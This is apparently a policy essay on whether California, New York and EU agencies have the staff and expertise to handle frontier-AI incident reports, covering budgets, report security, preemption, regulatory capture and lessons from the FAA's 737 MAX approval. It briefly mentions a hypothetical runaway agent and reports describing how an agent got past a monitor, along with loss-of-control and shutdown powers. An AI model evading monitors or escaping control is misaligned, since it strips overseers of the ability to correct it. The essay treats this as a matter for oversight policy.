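According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the proposal for the two positions was for $618,000 a year, in an office with 1,914 positions. The same budget proposed three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations. The state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, would get eight positions and $2.2 million for SB 53. In March, the subcommittee's staff recommended leaving these proposals open, so the final figures may differ.

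The split between the two offices looks like an accident. In August 2025, when the bill still sent incident reports to the Attorney General, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that his department expected to need eight attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, and could not absorb the cost. Amendments then moved the reports to Cal OES, too late for the legislature's analysis to include that office's costs. The department's request stayed at eight positions. It still has plenty of work investigating and suing, but Cal OES was left to read the reports with whatever resources remained.

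Two people may be enough for now, because SB 53 sets a high bar for what companies must report (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The state read the law as excluding even the Hugging Face breach.

A wider reporting duty would change that. By one security executive's count, there were more than 80 incidents in four months this year, or about 240 a year. Suppose all of them are reported, a first look takes three hours per report, and ten of the 240 reports describe something serious. If the first look flags nine of those ten and 10% of the harmless ones, 32 reports get a closer reading and one serious report is missed. At 100 hours per closer reading, the whole job takes about 3,900 hours a year, more than the perhaps 3,600 hours that two people work. Reading quarterly summaries from eight developers, at 30 hours per summary, would raise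 the total to nearly 4,900 hours, enough work for almost three people.

These guesses suggest that California needs a few very good engineers more than a large bureaucracy. Such engineers may be harder to get, because the proposal works out to $309,000 per position, including overheads, and AI companies pay experienced engineers far more.

California is considering a much larger role for its agencies. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state's recommendations of 18 November include safety standards, ongoing oversight, and the authority to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, adds that developers would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, and that most reporting deadlines would fall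 from 15 days to two. Wiblin strongly supports the plan but warns that there aren't enough qualified evaluators, and that the state has to fund the agencies and start hiring soon. To use the shutdown power well, officials would need engineers on call at all hours who can judge whether a danger is real.

Cal OES's record with complicated technology is not encouraging. It planned to finish a new emergency-call system by 2022, at an estimated five-year cost of $132 million. By March 2026 the state had spent $456.6 million, and the expected completion date had slipped to 2030. The pandemic caused some of the delay, and an emergency-call network is a far bigger project than a reporting portal. More worryingly, the Senate agenda says the office's earlier updates to the legislature had omitted or understated significant problems.

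### New York and Brussels

| Body | Main task | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Receives incident reports and internal-use summaries | 2 positions and $618,000 a year proposed |
| California Department of Justice | Enforces SB 53 | 8 positions and $2.2 million proposed for 2026–27 |
| California Department of Technology | Reviews which developers the law covers | 1 manager, plus $360,000 once for temporary help |
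| New York's DIGIT | Registers large developers and receives reports | Charges on large developers |
| New York Attorney General's AI unit | Sues developers that break the law | Hiring began by November 2026 |
| New York's evaluation centre | Tests AI systems and helps DIGIT review frameworks | $55 million in donations and capital |
| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | 38 staff added in 2026 |

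The figures for California's Department of Technology come from another agenda by the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee (2026). The department's one new manager is supposed to follow federal and international standards, consult industry and academics, assess the risks of frontier models, and coordinate with three other parts of the state government. One person is unlikely to do all of this well.

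New York's funding arrangement is better because the charges on developers are compulsory, so a company can't punish DIGIT by withholding payment, as a client can with an auditor. DIGIT's parent, the Department of Financial Services, has years of experience with banks' confidential records and already receives their reports of cyberattacks. The new evaluation centre at Binghamton University should supply technical knowledge that a financial regulator lacks. The Paypers (2026) reports that the centre has $55 million in funding, which would come to $11 million a year if spread over five years. The centre's independence will depend partly on who its donors are.

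The legal side is less ready. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported on 18 November, 44 days before the law took effect, that Attorney General Letitia James had named a leader for her AI unit and was still hiring. Her office can sue over missing reports and false statements, while DIGIT reads the reports and can impose penalties for some disclosure violations. If a DIGIT analyst notices that a company's account is inconsistent, the case may have to move to another office before anyone can act on it.

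The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers and more people, but also more companies to monitor. Financial Express notes that its 38 new staff will help monitor developers ranging from startups to OpenAI and DeepSeek. That is roughly one new official for each company that received the office's August request about training data.

### Keeping the reports safe

An incident report may explain how an agent got past a monitor that other companies still use. A federal security programme required American chemical plants to send the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) similarly sensitive files, which assessed their vulnerabilities and set out plans for protecting dangerous chemicals. In January 2024 an intruder broke into the system that held these files. CISA found no evidence that anyone had copied the data, but warned that the intruder might have had access to it. The programme's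 legal authority had expired almost six months earlier, so CISA could no longer require plants to submit the files, but it was still storing those it had received.

SB 53 addresses some of these risks. It requires Cal OES to limit access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, but sets no such limit for reports of incidents involving released models. Its public-records exemption also covers internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports. If the state sends a copy of a report to a federal agency, federal records law applies to that copy. Federal law also protects confidential business information, but the federal agency would decide what qualifies.

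The reporting section sets no date for deleting anything. Indefinite storage helps an investigator compare this year's incidents with those of five years ago, but it also leaves more for a thief to steal. The state could keep its record of the decision and delete the technical details once developers have fixed the flaw. By contrast, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that California will require auditors to keep audit reports and supporting documents for at least ten years under a registration scheme that becomes mandatory in 2029. The rule preserves evidence for lawsuits, but sensitive material about frontier models will pile up at small firms with uneven security.

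Rivals may learn what a developer reported even if nobody steals the files. There are so few frontier developers that a single entry for a stolen model in Cal OES's anonymised annual totals might identify the company. The office could reduce this risk by combining several years or categories, but the report would be less useful. Officials who later join a competitor can also share what they have read.

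### One incident, several forms

Northgate would also have to report its runaway agent to New York and Illinois, and very probably to the EU's AI Office. The duties overlap heavily, but the deadlines, definitions and recipients differ. During the first three days, the engineers who can explain the incident to officials would also be the ones trying to stop the agent.

This problem is worse in American cyber policy. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security reported that 22 federal agencies administered 45 requirements to report cyber incidents. It recommended common definitions, a model timeline and a shared form.

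A shared form for AI incidents would need to use the broadest definition of an incident and let the company mark which laws apply. It would have to record when the incident happened, when the company discovered it, and when the company had reason to believe it was reportable, because the deadlines start at different moments. Each case would need a number that stayed the same through later updates. The company would also need a way to limit an answer to certain recipients, since the AI Office may have a right to information that California doesn't. The platform Narayan proposed for financial regulators to share reports could carry such a form. Governments would find it easier to agree on this form than on a single law, since each could keep its own rules about what a company must do next.

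Reporting costs are modest for the largest companies. If 15 people handled all of Northgate's reporting at $400,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $6 million a year, or 0.3% of its revenue. The same team would cost 1.2% of revenue at a company just above the states' $500 million threshold, and less than 0.01% at a company with revenue of $65 billion. These staffing figures are illustrative and exclude the cost of evaluations and security that the company might not otherwise have paid for. A second state with nearly identical rules adds little to the total, but one with different rules might require another safety framework.

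SB 53 includes a way to avoid duplicate reporting. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's and which is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. If it doesn't follow that standard, it violates SB 53, so California could still penalise it. If the federal standard weakens, Cal OES must withdraw the designation.

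But the federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California. Cal OES could therefore designate an equivalent rule and stop receiving incident reports, unless federal officials chose to pass them on. Cal OES should get a written agreement from those officials to share the reports before it designates any rule.

### Washington against the state laws

The Trump administration prefers a single national policy. According to Mondaq, the president signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the federal Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with national policy, linked some federal funding to states' compliance, and called for a federal law that would override state rules. The proposed override made exceptions for child safety, states' own use of AI, and computing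 infrastructure such as data centres, but not for catastrophic risk.

An executive order alone can't override state law in this way. That takes an act of Congress, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Wiblin reports hearing in Washington that an override is very unlikely before the new Congress arrives in January. He sees court challenges as the bigger risk, especially claims that the laws restrict free speech, reach beyond California's borders or allow a shutdown without due process. The second claim has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers in other states house their pigs.

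There is a serious case for a national law. Frontier models are used across state lines as soon as they are released, and federal agencies have the relevant intelligence and many of the cleared experts. It's also odd for voters in one state to set the safety rules for a product used everywhere. If each of the 50 states defined an incident differently, companies would spend much effort on paperwork that didn't make anyone safer.

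For frontier AI, though, the patchwork of state laws is still small. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among state bills on safety frameworks. Counting bills exaggerates the differences because, as UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* points out, many of those introduced in New York, New Jersey and California stall. Senator Wiener told a conference in February that it was "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He is defending his own law, but his objection is valid while federal testing remains voluntary.

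People who want a federal law disagree about what it should contain. Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for leaving room for experiment by requiring disclosure instead of rigid technical measures or approval before release. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

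ARI has the better argument on a national standard. A state can pass a limited law and leave Congress or another state to do more, but a federal law that overrides state laws prevents states from going further. Congress could reasonably replace state reporting duties with a single federal duty that is at least as strong, provided the reports go to an agency with the staff to use them. Overriding the state laws first and promising to write the replacement later would leave officials with less information than they have now.

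### Who knows enough to regulate

Regulatory capture can happen when companies lobby for weaker rules. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened SB 53. This kind of influence is at least partly visible, because journalists can compare drafts of a bill and ask who wanted the changes.

When officials adopt a company's view of a problem because nobody else can explain it to them, the influence is harder to notice. Few people understand frontier AI, and they move between policy research, government and the companies. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, now works at Cal OES, which should help the office make the decisions the study examines. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another co-author and one of the three leaders of the 2025 report behind SB 53, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a member of the study's advisory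 group, has joined OpenAI.

An agency that refused to hire anyone with industry experience would have trouble finding people who could read a training log. But an official who hopes to work at a developer in two years may hesitate to call that developer's safety argument poor. California's new rules bar an auditing firm from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the client for the work under audit. Agencies could apply the same limit to officials who review a developer, and a similar limit to officials who leave to join a developer.

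The agencies also need some knowledge that doesn't come from the developers. The evaluation centre at Binghamton could provide it, and so could university researchers, as long as they can test models themselves and don't depend on developers for funding.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The FAA has regulated aircraft for decades and employs far more engineers than any AI agency is likely to have soon, yet it too lacked essential knowledge when it approved the 737 MAX.

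American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's staff, who check the company's designs on the agency's behalf while the company pays their salaries. An FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this system. Delegation makes sense because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft best and the FAA lacks the resources to repeat all their work. But the agency can delegate so much that its own staff no longer know which questions to ask.

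MCAS, the software that contributed to both crashes, pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In Boeing's early design, it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees and activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could activate repeatedly, and a false reading from a single sensor was enough to trigger it.

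Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but the officials who decided what pilots had to learn about the aircraft believed that MCAS still had its original, narrow role, and they agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. The FAA had reports, meetings and approval procedures, but the people making the decision had an out-of-date description of the system.

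The agency also struggled to act on what it learned later. In December 2018, after the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA had already ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second one crashed in March 2019.

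In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and significant changes to them. The law also requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and it penalizes managers who interfere with those employees' work. Before the FAA delegates certain critical design work, it must review the company's assumptions about how pilots will respond. The FAA had already taken back the final safety sign-off on each new 737 MAX in 2019, and it returned part of that job to Boeing only in September 2025.

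An AI agency could copy the duty to immediately disclose changes. A developer might send officials an assessment of one checkpoint and then give the model new tools or another month of reinforcement learning. If the engineers who know about these changes never speak to the officials reviewing the assessment, the officials will be judging an outdated version of the model. A named reviewer for each frontier model, with a right to call the developer's engineers directly, would help more than another quarterly form.

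The FAA's reforms concentrated on how it approves designs. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX over Oregon because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that should have held it in place. Nobody died. Investigators found that the FAA had failed to make sure Boeing corrected repeated problems in its factory.
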